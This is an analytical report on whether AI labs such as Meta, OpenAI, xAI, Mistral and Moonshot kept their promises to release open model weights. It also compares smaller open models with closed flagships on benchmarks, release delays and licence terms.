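On the same day, Zuckerberg published a long essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. Most of it argues that the world will be safer if very capable AI is widely available. He warned that the most dangerous course would be for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. He proposed several ways to spread AI widely, including free apps and low prices, but did not commit to opening Meta's best models. On weights, he wrote only that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon".

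The word "some" allows Meta to keep its flagship closed. Meta kept this promise by releasing Glimmer and, later, Muse Spark Open. Muse Spark Open's licence restricts some commercial use, so it isn't open source under a strict definition. But Meta had for years called Llama models with restrictive licences "open source", and few developers would have expected the term to mean anything stricter this time.

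Commercial pressure may help explain Meta's return to open weights. Reuters reported in *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) that Chinese companies were leading in open-weight models and that Zuckerberg wanted the US government to make it easier for American companies to compete. Two days after his essay came out, Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max.

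### Why the delay mattered

On 2 September, Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3, which it called its most capable model. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that Meta had not decided whether to publish the model's weights but still planned to publish those of version 1.2. (Constantin also pointed out that open weights wouldn't exempt so powerful a model from the EU's rules on systemic risk.) Meta made no promise about version 1.3 that could be judged as kept or broken.

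On 12 October Meta launched a stronger series, Muse Wonder, through its API and its coding tool. Three days later it finally released the weights of version 1.2 as Muse Spark Open.

| Model | Launched | How people could use it on 15 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 August | As a download, in the form of Muse Spark Open |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August | As a download |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 2 September | Only through Meta |
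| Muse Wonder | 12 October | Only through Meta |

If "in the coming weeks" means within about two months, the deadline was 10 October, and Meta missed it by five days. The release was later still if judged by the phrase "the next few weeks". The delay mattered mainly because, during the wait, Meta replaced the promised model with a better one and then launched another that was better again. Developers who heard in August that they would get Meta's best model got its third-best series or version in October.

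Meta kept its promise to release version 1.2. But a lab that releases a new model every month or so can promise to open its current flagship, wait ten weeks, and never have to give away the model it is mainly selling. Alibaba, by contrast, opened Qwen3.8-Max nine days after its official launch, while it was still the company's best model. For anyone who wants access to a lab's strongest model, the release date therefore matters as much as which model is named.

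### How Muse Spark Open differs from the hosted model

Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active, and can handle a million tokens at once. According to *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), a post by the Meta team that works on the PyTorch programming library, Muse Spark Open is the August model with additional safety training.

Meta added this training because a downloaded model is easier to misuse than a hosted one. When people use Muse Spark through Meta, the company can run separate programs that block dangerous requests or answers. Someone who downloads the weights can leave those programs out, so the model itself has to refuse.

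The weights therefore differ from those behind the API. If the hospital had spent August checking version 1.2's summaries, it would have to recheck some of them in case the extra training had, for example, made the model refuse to discuss overdoses. Scientists might also be unable to reproduce a result from the hosted model exactly.

Still, Muse Spark Open seems close enough to what Meta promised to count as a promise kept in full. It accepts images and audio as well as text, whereas Alibaba left vision out of the downloadable Qwen3.8-Max. Most people would also expect extra safety training before a lab publishes weights it can't take back. If Meta had removed image input, the verdict would have been "kept in part".

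Muse Spark Open is more practical to run than its size suggests. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes running it on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 816 gigabytes and fit in the computers' combined memory, but at two bytes they would need more than 1.6 terabytes.

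Speed depends mostly on the active parameters, because the computer has to read those from memory for every token. At one byte each, 42 billion parameters are 42 gigabytes, and Apple's chip can read 1.2 terabytes per second:

42 GB ÷ 1,200 GB per second = 0.035 seconds per token

That allows at most about 29 tokens per second if the two machines take turns, which is faster than most people read. Llama 3.1 405B has half as many total parameters, but it is a dense model, so it would generate only about three tokens per second on the same hardware. So although Meta's 2026 release was further from its best model than the 2024 release was, more people could plausibly run it themselves.

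### The licence

Meta released Muse Spark Open under its own Muse Model License. Meta says the licence has "limited commercial terms, which allow many developers to use the model for free". "Many" implies that some developers have to pay or reach an agreement with Meta first. Meta doesn't state in the announcement which developers these are or what they would have to do, so a large company would need its lawyers to read the licence before building on the model.

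Seven companies, including Groq, Together AI and Nebius, offered the model through their own APIs from the first day, so customers can choose between hosts. But Meta calls several of these companies its partners, and Kitson (2026) writes in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Nebius has received substantial investment from Meta. Depending on the terms, a host without such ties might find it harder to get permission to offer the model.

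The licence doesn't change the verdict on the August pledge, because Meta promised weights without specifying a licence. A startup would probably notice little difference between this licence and Glimmer's Apache 2.0, but the difference could determine which of the two models a large cloud company offers. The company could not have known this in August.

### How far Muse Spark Open trailed Muse Wonder

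Muse Spark Open was one version behind in its own line and one series behind Muse Wonder. The gap with version 1.3 is probably smaller, because the two share a base model and their differences come from later training. Muse Wonder uses a larger and stronger base model.

Kitson reported that Meta had published no performance data for Wonder, but Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) includes test results, among them a comparison of Muse Wonder Full, the top model in the series, with Muse Spark 1.3. Meta's researchers tested both models on the kinds of tasks they had focused on in the later stages of training and on other kinds. Both models did better when they had longer to reason. But Wonder Full did better on the less familiar tasks than its results on the familiar ones would suggest, given how Spark's results on the two compared.

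Meta's explanation is that training on particular tasks carries over better to other tasks when the base model is stronger. If so, Muse Spark Open probably has the same weakness as version 1.3, and developers can't easily fix it by fine-tuning. They might bring the open model up to Wonder's level at a task such as checking insurance claims, but it would be more likely than Wonder to make mistakes when a customer asked for something new.

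Wang has since been plainer than Zuckerberg about what Meta will release. He said in October that Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance, though it wants to keep offering good open alternatives. Llama developers could have used such a clear warning in 2024. Developers now have no good reason to buy servers in the hope of running Muse Wonder. It is harder to predict whether Meta will open Muse Spark 1.3, because it is no longer the company's most advanced model and Meta had left the matter undecided.

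## Promises by OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Moonshot

In 2019, OpenAI held back the strongest version of GPT-2 while releasing weaker ones, as Alibaba and Meta later did with their own models. OpenAI eventually released the strongest version too. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, promised to open its old flagships after newer ones had replaced them. Mistral, a French company, and Moonshot, a Chinese one, promised to release the weights of their current flagships by a certain date.

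Mistral and Moonshot kept their promises. OpenAI kept its one clear promise after two delays. xAI has the worst record of the four: it kept one promise in part and apparently broke another.

| When | Who said what | Kind of statement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | OpenAI plans to release the largest GPT-2 in a few months, unless something changes its mind | Statement of intention | None to judge, but would count as kept |
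| March 2025 | OpenAI will release an open-weight language model "in the coming months" | Specific promise | Kept |
| August 2025 | xAI will open-source Grok 2 the following week | Specific promise | Kept in part, and a week late |
| August 2025 | xAI will open-source Grok 3 in about six months | Specific promise | Broken, as far as anyone can tell |
| July 2026 | Moonshot will release the weights of Kimi K3 by 27 July | Specific promise | Kept |
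| October 2026 | Mistral will release the weights of Large 4 by the end of the month | Specific promise | Kept |
| October 2026 | Moonshot will release the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by 4 November | Specific promise | Kept |
| October 2026 | Mistral is committed to releasing its models openly | General commitment | Untestable |

### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and released only the smallest of its four versions. Tech Brew's *OpenAI is rethinking its open-weights strategy* calls GPT-2 the first model that could write convincingly realistic text from scratch, and says OpenAI thought it too dangerous in the wrong hands. The company worried that people would use the larger versions to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It released them one at a time over the next nine months so it could see how people used each one.

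| Parameters | Released | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February 2019 | Not reported |
| 355 million | May 2019 | 6.07 |
| 774 million | August 2019 | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | November 2019 | 6.91 |

The scores come from researchers at Cornell University, who asked people how credible they found text from each model. None of the four models is large by today's standards. The biggest takes up about 3 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

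In August, with one version of GPT-2 left to release, OpenAI wrote that its "current plan" was to publish it in a few months. It said this might change if its research partners found something worrying, or if people misused the 774-million-parameter version. Four groups were studying the models. Cornell looked at how easily people fell for generated disinformation, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies at how extremists might use GPT-2, the University of Oregon at bias, and the University of Texas at whether software could detect the output.

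OpenAI's August statement expressed an intention and did not oblige it to release the model, because it openly kept the right to change its mind. It published the model in November, so if the statement counts as a conditional promise, OpenAI kept it.

For nine months, OpenAI let people download small GPT-2 models but withheld a larger one, much as Alibaba does now with Qwen4. But OpenAI had said what it planned to do with the larger model and what might stop that plan, which Alibaba hasn't done for Qwen4-Max.

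### What OpenAI concluded

OpenAI published its findings with the final release. The Cornell credibility scores had made it more willing to go ahead. Going from 355 million to 774 million parameters had raised credibility by 0.65 points, but doubling the size again added only 0.19, so by that measure the final model offered a propagandist little more than the previous one.

The Middlebury researchers showed that people could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. OpenAI had seen people discuss using the model for spam and phishing but had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

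OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95 percent of text from the largest model, but said this wasn't accurate enough to use on its own. It had estimated in August that a working system might need at least 99.9 percent accuracy, because most text online was written by people. On a website with 10,000 genuine comments, a detector that wrongly flagged 5 percent of human writing would flag 500 comments, compared with ten if it wrongly flagged 0.1 percent.

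The nine months without visible misuse of GPT-2 were only partly reassuring. OpenAI thought misuse would become more likely as models grew more reliable and coherent, so GPT-2's record was weak evidence about its successors. OpenAI also admitted that it couldn't know of every threat.

By November, withholding the last model offered less protection than it had in February, because more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and others had published larger language models since August. OpenAI went through with its plan partly to give other developers a complete example of a staged release.

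OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020 as a commercial product behind an API, and it has kept its main GPT models API-only since then. It doesn't seem to have promised to release the weights of any specific one of these models, although Musk, one of its founders, later sued the company over its founding promises.

### The open model of 2025

OpenAI continued to release some other kinds of model, such as Whisper, which transcribes speech, but it published no open-weight language model for more than five years. In January 2025, soon after the Chinese lab DeepSeek had impressed many people with its open R1 model, Sam Altman said, as Willison recorded, that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history".

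At the end of March, OpenAI announced that it would release an open-weight language model "in the coming months". The promise was specific in that it identified a broad class of model and a rough deadline. OpenAI didn't say how good the model would be or how it would compare with the models it sold.

Altman then postponed the release twice. In June he said the model would come later in the summer because the research team had come up with something unexpected that needed more time. In July, a week before the planned launch, he postponed it again without giving a new date. He said OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). Aidan Clark, who led research on the model, gave as a reason that it "can't be deprecated", which is true of any model whose weights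 are released.

The word "indefinitely" in that headline was accurate, but the wait lasted less than four weeks. On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under the Apache 2.0 licence. Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* that the larger model can run on a single Nvidia chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one on a good laptop.

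OpenAI's promise counts as kept. It promised one model "in the coming months", which is vague, and it seems fair to allow six months, the same as for a promise with no date. OpenAI delivered two models in a little over four months. The delays were annoying for anyone who had planned around June or July, but a lab can push back its internal dates without breaking a promise that allowed more time.

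Two days later, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and kept it closed. The company hadn't promised otherwise. *Open weights and AI for all* (2025), which OpenAI published with the open models, repeats the company's view that the choice between open and closed AI is a false one and that "we need both". This view explains why OpenAI released two models, but it doesn't commit the company to releasing any more.

### Why gpt-oss isn't a small GPT-5

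Like Alibaba, OpenAI kept its flagship closed and released smaller models. But OpenAI built gpt-oss separately, to give away, rather than as a smaller variant of GPT-5, whereas Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B is a smaller variant of Qwen4-Max.

Dylan Patel, who founded the research firm SemiAnalysis, wrote before the release that OpenAI had used only publicly known components in the architecture. According to Goldman, Patel thought this was deliberate, because it let the company publish a useful model without revealing how its best ones worked. Aleksa Gordic, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told Goldman that Meta and Mistral had also left proprietary information out of their open releases. Gordic thought this was the best companies could do if they wanted to both help developers and protect their business.

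The distinction hardly matters to someone who just wants a model to run. A hospital that summarises notes with gpt-oss-120b has no reason to care whether GPT-5 uses the same kind of attention. It matters more to researchers. A researcher who finds an odd behaviour in Qwen4-35B-A3B can reasonably suspect that Qwen4-Max shares it, since the two models share much of their design. The same inference from gpt-oss to GPT-5 would be weaker. A promise of "smaller variants" of a flagship is therefore worth a bit more than a promise of "an open model", even if the two models are equally capable.

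In October 2025, OpenAI also released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that sort content according to rules the user writes. They were fine-tuned versions of the two August models, so they added a use for that generation but did not replace it.

### xAI and last year's flagship

Musk's company, xAI, began by releasing a current model. On 17 March 2024, it published the weights and code of Grok-1 under Apache 2.0 (Willison, 2024, *Grok-1 code and model weights release*), as Musk had said earlier that week it would. Grok-1 had 314 billion parameters and came as a single download of about 318 gigabytes. It was a base model, so people couldn't load it and get the Grok they knew from X, Musk's social network.

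When xAI unveiled Grok 3 in February 2025, Musk said the company would open each version once the next one was fully out. He said it would open Grok 2 when Grok 3 was mature and stable, probably within a few months. The promise covers every flagship, not just the small models. But only xAI can say when a model is "mature", and a company that keeps improving its newest model can always say that it isn't mature yet.

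Musk gave a firmer date in early August 2025, saying xAI would open-source Grok 2 the following week. xAI released the model on 23 August, a week late. Musk called it Grok 2.5 and wrote that it "was our best model last year", as Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* reported.

The licence was a bigger problem than the week's delay. xAI had released Grok-1 under Apache 2.0 but used its own terms for Grok 2.5. Beebom's *Elon Musk Open-Sources Grok 2.5; Pledges Grok 3 Release in Six Months* describes the licence as non-commercial, while Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* says only that it limits commercial derivatives. Tim Kellogg, an AI engineer, complained of "some anti-competitive terms". Under any of these descriptions, businesses had less freedom to use Grok 2.5 than Grok-1.

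Musk had promised to "open source" the model without naming a licence, and xAI's only previous language model release had put no limits on businesses, so developers could reasonably have expected the same terms again. Because xAI released the weights on narrower terms, the fairest verdict is "kept in part". Someone who only wanted to study the model would find that harsh, because the release gave them everything they needed.

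It is also unclear how useful a year-old flagship is. Grok 2.5 has 268 billion parameters, so at 4 bits each it takes up 134 gigabytes, far too much for a home computer. Companies with the right servers had better options by August 2025, when Beebom named Qwen3, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 as the leading open models. All four were newer than Grok 2.5. Old flagships are probably most useful to researchers who want to compare generations of models or repeat a study from when the model was in use, and these researchers also mind the wait least.

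### Grok 3

In the post that announced Grok 2.5, Musk wrote that xAI would open-source Grok 3 "in about 6 months". That put the release in late February 2026, when Grok 3 would have been a year old.

On 8 February, someone on X asked about making Grok 3 openly available, and Musk replied "Yes". This repeated his August promise to release the model but didn't fulfill it, although TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) says the confirmation "fulfills" the pledge. The original deadline still applied, because Musk gave no new date and didn't withdraw the old one.

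xAI doesn't seem to have made Grok 3 available for download. It is hard to prove that a company hasn't published something, but news of Grok-1 and Grok 2.5 spread within hours, and a Grok 3 download would have attracted at least as much attention. "About six months" allows some leeway, perhaps until April, but by December xAI was more than nine months past the date Musk gave. Even if the six months restarted with his "Yes", they ended in August. The promise counts as broken unless xAI has released the model very quietly.

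xAI did publish other things in the meantime. In January 2026 it released the algorithm that picks posts for people's feeds on X. In July it released the code of Grok Build, a tool that lets programmers use Grok from the command line. The second release came a day after users found that the tool could upload whole folders of their files to the company's cloud storage. One user said it had taken passwords and private photos, according to Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*.

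Publishing the code under Apache 2.0 is useful because it lets people check what the tool does with their files. But the code only sends requests to a model on the company's servers. Nobody can use it to run Grok themselves, so publishing it doesn't count towards the promise.

### Mistral's changing licences

Three researchers founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023, and the company became known for giving models away. It released its first models, such as Mistral 7B, under Apache 2.0. In February 2024 it launched Mistral Large, its first flagship available only through a paid service, and many of its early fans felt let down. It has since released each model in the Large series on different terms.

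| Model | Launched | Total parameters | Weights | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | Not disclosed | Closed | Through the API |
| Large 2 | July 2024 | 123 billion | Mistral Research License | Through the API or by agreement |
| Large 3 | December 2025 | 675 billion | Apache 2.0 | Free for everyone |
| Large 4 | October 2026 | About 1 trillion | Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License | Free, except for companies that sell model hosting |

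Large 2 was open-weight, but its licence allowed only research and non-commercial use, and companies had to pay for the API, as Willison pointed out in *Mistral Large 2*. Mistral retired the model on 30 March 2025, eight months after its launch, though people who had downloaded it could keep using it.

In 2025, Mistral also tried the arrangement that Alibaba now has with Qwen4. In June it launched a reasoning model called Magistral. It released the 24-billion-parameter Magistral Small under Apache 2.0 but kept the stronger version, Magistral Medium, closed. A month earlier it had launched another strong model, Medium 3, without releasing its weights.

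In December 2025, Mistral published all four models of its new generation under Apache 2.0, including Large 3, which it called its most capable model to date. Someone looking at Mistral that summer might have expected it to follow OpenAI, releasing small models to the public and reserving large ones for customers. Past practice was about as poor a guide to Mistral's next flagship as it was to Alibaba's.

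### Large 4 and the end-of-month promise

When Mistral launched a preview of Large 4 on 6 October 2026, it wrote: "We will release the weights by the end of the month." The promise names the model, sets a deadline and has no conditions. Mistral said it would use the time to let security experts, selected partners and government authorities test the model for dangerous behaviour, but it didn't make the release depend on the results.

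Only the licence was missing. Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), a French article published three days after the launch, observed that the announcement used the word "open-weight" six times while Mistral's technical documentation listed both the weights and the licence as "Coming soon". The documentation for Large 3 listed its licence as Apache 2.0. The complaint was fair, because a cloud company deciding in early October whether to prepare for Large 4 couldn't know if it would be allowed to offer the model.

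Mistral published the weights on 29 October, keeping the promise in its own announcement to release them by the end of the month. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’*, had reported that the company planned to release them on the 27th, two days earlier.

Mistral used the three weeks for more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, and the model it released to the public was better than the preview. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming from the command line, rose from 28 to 41 percent, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. The downloadable version of Large 4 also accepts images, unlike that of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max.

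Mistral did hold one version back. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) notes that the testers had used a version of Large 4 with looser restrictions and stronger hacking abilities, which is still available only to selected partners. This doesn't affect the verdict, because Mistral had never offered that version to the public.

### Who may host Large 4

Cornelißen (2026) judges in *Mistral Large 4* that the licence turned out more generous than many had feared. It is based on the MIT licence and lets people use, change, retrain and share the model, including for profit. But a company that sells "model as a service", or has an affiliate that does, needs a separate agreement with Mistral for any commercial use.

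The licence defines this business as giving outsiders access to the model through an API or a hosted endpoint, where they have meaningful control over the input. It allows a company to build Large 4 into one feature of its accounting software, but not to rent out raw access. Cornelißen thinks the line is unclear for products that let customers type almost anything, since the licence doesn't explain how much control is "meaningful".

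The hospital from the earlier example could therefore run Large 4 in its own building without asking anyone for permission, though even the compressed version needs four of Nvidia's large data-centre processors. If the hospital wanted a local cloud company to run the model instead, that company would first have to reach an agreement with Mistral.

Alibaba and Moonshot also restrict hosting, but only by companies above a certain size. Cornelißen gives Moonshot's threshold for Kimi K3 as $20 million in revenue across the whole corporate group, and Alibaba's for Qwen3.8-Max as $50 million. Mistral sets no threshold, so even a tiny host has to ask permission. But Mistral sets no requirements for ordinary products, while Moonshot requires very large ones to display the model's name.

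Each of these labs released its flagship for free in the second half of 2026 but kept some control over who could sell it. This is understandable, since they earn money from their models by hosting them.

With the weights, Mistral published a commitment to "building the world's most capable models and releasing them openly". This goes further than most such statements because it seems to cover the best models, not just some of them. If Mistral kept Large 5 closed, critics could quote this commitment with some justification. But it doesn't name a model, and Mistral could reply that it was describing an ambition. Large 4 isn't among the world's most capable models anyway, since it trails several Chinese open models as well as the closed ones. The verdict is therefore "untestable".

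### Moonshot's dated promises

Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, has made the most precise promises of any lab here. It launched Kimi K3 through its API in July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. The model finished just behind the best American ones on many benchmarks, so its weights were valuable. Hugging Face's *Upcoming release* (2026) page counted down the days, hours and minutes, and let people sign up for an email when the files arrived. With less than two days to go, it showed 230 people waiting.

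Moonshot released the weights on the 27th, "as promised", according to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). They took up 1.56 terabytes, or about 4.5 bits for each of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters, so Moonshot published the model in compressed form.

Moonshot did the same again when it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October (24 October in Beijing). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced that "the full model weights will be released by Nov 4". K3.1 Pro was the company's most capable model, with the same base as K3 but much more post-training. Some journalists softened the wording. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), for example, reported that the company "plans to publish" the weights, which describes an intention rather than a promise.

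For twelve days, people could use K3.1 Pro but not download it. During that time, Maier (2026) wrote in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that "open-weight" described an intention, and that nobody outside Moonshot could check its benchmark results. This caution was sensible, because Moonshot's launch post had called the model open-weight while the weights were still on the company's own servers. But Moonshot met its own deadline by publishing the weights on 4 November. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company had removed hacking material from the training data before the release.

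Both promises count as fully kept, perhaps partly because Moonshot made them so soon before the releases. A lab that expects to release weights in twelve days has probably finished the model, decided on the release and done most of the preparation. When Musk promised Grok 3 six months ahead, a lot could still change, including whether he wanted to release it. Moonshot's promises were not easy, though, because the company was giving rivals a model it had only just begun to sell. Still, developers have more reason to trust a release date next week than one next year, even from the same lab.

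Moonshot has kept its promises, but its terms have gradually tightened. In April 2026 it released Kimi K2.6 and its weights at the same time, according to CnTechPost's *Moonshot releases and open-sources latest model Kimi K2.6* (2026). With K3 it began selling access first and publishing the weights later. Kimi K2 came out in July 2025 under an MIT licence with one addition, which required products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. K3's licence added the agreement for larger hosts.

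None of this broke a promise, and eleven or twelve days is a short wait. But Moonshot has a bigger business to protect than it used to. CnTechPost put its annual recurring revenue above $100 million after the release of an earlier model, K2.5, and its valuation at $18 billion. Moonshot's promises covered K3 and K3.1 Pro by name and don't oblige it to open later models.

### Google's two families

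Google sells access to its Gemini models and gives away a separate family called Gemma. It launched Gemma in February 2024 and said it had built the models with the same research and technology as Gemini. An analyst quoted by Tech Brew listed Gemma among the open rivals that had put pressure on OpenAI by the spring of 2025. Gemini has stayed closed, and in late October 2026 a Gemini model led the independent ranking that Cornelißen cited.

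Google doesn't seem to have ever promised to release Gemini's weights, so there is no promise to judge it by. Its flagship is as closed as OpenAI's and more closed than Mistral's or Moonshot's, but Google has disappointed fewer people than Meta did with Behemoth because it never led them to expect an open flagship.

Google's separate names for Gemini and Gemma probably make its promises clearer. Under the definition used here, a Gemma model isn't a smaller variant of Gemini, because the two don't belong to the same named generation. If Google promised "more Gemma models", nobody would take that to include Gemini. Alibaba calls both its flagship and its small open model Qwen4, so a promise of "Qwen4 models" would cover Qwen4-Max unless the company specified "smaller" models.

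## How far a smaller open model can replace the flagship

On one widely used index, Qwen4-35B-A3B does almost as well as Mistral's trillion-parameter Large 4 but far worse than Qwen4-Max. The small model may still be good enough for a hospital that wants short summaries of patients' notes. But a researcher who wants to know why Qwen4-Max behaves as it does can't find out by studying a different model.

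### The gap within Qwen4

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently of their developers, combines several benchmark results into one score, the Intelligence Index. Qwen4-Max's reported score is 43. Qwen4-35B-A3B scored 25 at its highest reasoning setting, according to 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026).

The difference between the two scores is meaningful only if both come from the same version of the index, which Artificial Analysis changes often. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* lists the nine tests in version 4.1.1, which covered professional work, customer service, command-line work, scientific programming, hard exam questions, research-level physics, factual recall and reading long documents. Qwen3.8-27B scored 52 on that version, but by December its score was 20, although the model hadn't changed. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* records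 one of the revisions in between, when the company replaced the customer-service test and adopted a newer version of the command-line test.

Qwen4-Max's 43 almost certainly doesn't come from version 4.1.1, because that would put it below a 27-billion-parameter model from the previous generation, which is implausible. The two Qwen4 scores are therefore probably comparable. They might still come from slightly different versions, so it is safer to treat the 18-point gap as approximate.

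Eighteen points is a large gap on the current scale. Qwen4-35B-A3B is only 5 points ahead of Qwen3.8-27B and 1 point behind Mistral Large 4. But the small model and the flagship might both do an easy job perfectly and both fail at a very hard one, so a score 58 percent as high doesn't make the small model 58 percent as good.

The Qwen team's own test results give a better idea of where the small model falls short. 智东西 compares it with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the 125-billion-parameter model that Alibaba released in August with the Qwen4 architecture. The table omits Qwen4-Max, which someone deciding whether to pay for that model would want to see, but it gives some idea of where extra parameters help.

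| Test | Subject | Qwen4-35B-A3B | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | Medical reasoning | 47.4 | 34.8 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Software engineering | 61.8 | 58.7 |
| FrontierCode-AA 2.0 | Software engineering | 16.1 | 27.1 |

The smaller model is newer, and better training probably explains its lead in medicine. The larger one is still ahead on FrontierCode, command-line work, multi-step professional tasks, and difficult science questions. If having 125 billion parameters still helps with the hardest work, having 2.4 trillion probably helps more.

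### How long small models take to catch up

People who can wait may care more about months than points. We can measure a small model's delay as

delay = release date of the small model − date when the same lab's flagship first scored as high

Qwen3.6-27B seems to have overtaken a much larger model very quickly. Its reported score on SWE-bench Verified was 77.2, against 76.2 for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which has almost 15 times as many parameters and which Alibaba had released 65 days earlier. The benchmark consists of 500 real problems from Python software projects, and a model solves one if its fix makes the project's tests pass.

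This result is less impressive than it sounds. One percentage point is five problems out of 500, so the two models effectively tied. Alibaba Cloud also reports a score of 75.0 for the older Qwen3.5-27B, which is from the same generation as the 397B model and was released within two weeks of it. Those two were only about six problems apart, so there was already barely any difference between a large and a small model on this benchmark. The 27B models are also small mainly in how much memory they need. Because they are dense, all 27 billion of their parameters are active, compared with 17 billion in the 397B model.

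The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a broader measure that gives a longer delay. An 8-point difference on the ECI is about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

| Model | Released | Access to this model | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507 | July 2025 | Weights | 145.8 |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | API only | 144.9 |
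| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | February 2026 | Weights | 146.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | February 2026 | Weights | 144.9 |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | April 2026 | API only | 150.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | April 2026 | Weights | 145.2 |

For the last four models, Epoch AI scored the versions that Alibaba hosts. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B matched Qwen3-Max, a trillion-parameter model that Alibaba had launched five months earlier. But Alibaba's best model in July 2025 had already scored slightly higher, so the delay was seven months by the strict definition. Neither figure is precise, because Epoch AI's margins of error are wide (141 to 151 for the small model).

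The small Qwen3.5 model was about 1 point behind the largest, whose weights were also downloadable, while the small Qwen3.6 model was 5 points behind the closed Qwen3.6-Max-Preview. People limited to the 35B model seem to have missed out on more in April than in February, but two generations with wide margins of error don't prove a pattern.

We can only guess at the delay for Qwen4. Alibaba's small models gained 5 points on the Intelligence Index in the 16 weeks between Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen4-35B-A3B. At that rate, a small Qwen model would need about 13 months to gain another 18 points and reach Qwen4-Max's level. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and a good new training method could shorten the time a lot. Still, the two months suggested by SWE-bench Verified look very optimistic.

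Nobody has promised that a lab's small models will catch up with its current flagship. If they do so within a year, the lab might argue that it withholds nothing for long, which is a fair point for anyone whose needs stay the same. The point is weaker for a startup whose competitors use the flagship, because by then those competitors will have moved on to a better model.

### Why one coding score may not carry over

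In a test like SWE-bench Verified, the model has access to the code it has to fix, so it doesn't need much stored knowledge about the world. To answer factual questions without looking anything up, a model needs the facts stored in its parameters, and a smaller model has fewer parameters. The hospital could partly solve this by giving its model a drug database to search, but the model would still have to detect when a question required a search.

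Small differences in reliability also add up over long tasks. Suppose a model gets each step right 99 percent of the time and can't recover from a mistake. It would complete a 100-step task with probability

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If a single error fails the task, a model that gets 99 percent of steps right would complete a 100-step task about 37 percent of the time. A model that gets 98 percent right would complete it only 13 percent of the time. A test with short tasks would hardly distinguish the two, yet the first model would finish almost three times as many tasks of this length. Real models can often correct their own mistakes, so the difference is usually smaller.

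The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar pattern when it tested AI models' hacking skills in July 2026. The strongest open-weight model it tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. AISI reported that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on narrow tasks as a closed model from four months before its release, but only about as well on longer exercises as one from seven months before.

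Open models can also be weaker on long documents. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 percent at finding several facts scattered through a million tokens of text, while the open DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41 percent. Qwen4-35B-A3B also accepts a million tokens, but a user would be wise to check how well it handles that much text before giving it a patient's entire medical history.

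Ordinary office work may be the most relevant test for many buyers. Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks based on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and building data tools. No model reliably met its standards. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the closed models did best on well-defined tasks like coding and data analysis, while the open-weight models struggled even with those. These open models were presumably among the best available, so a small one would probably have struggled more.

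### How far open models trail across the industry

Several researchers have measured how far the best open models trail the best closed ones, whichever lab made them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts the days between the release of an open model's weights and the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

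The delay was only 64 days when Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. It grows each day until someone releases a better open model, so an estimate made just after a big open release will show a shorter delay than one made just before. Raschka notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

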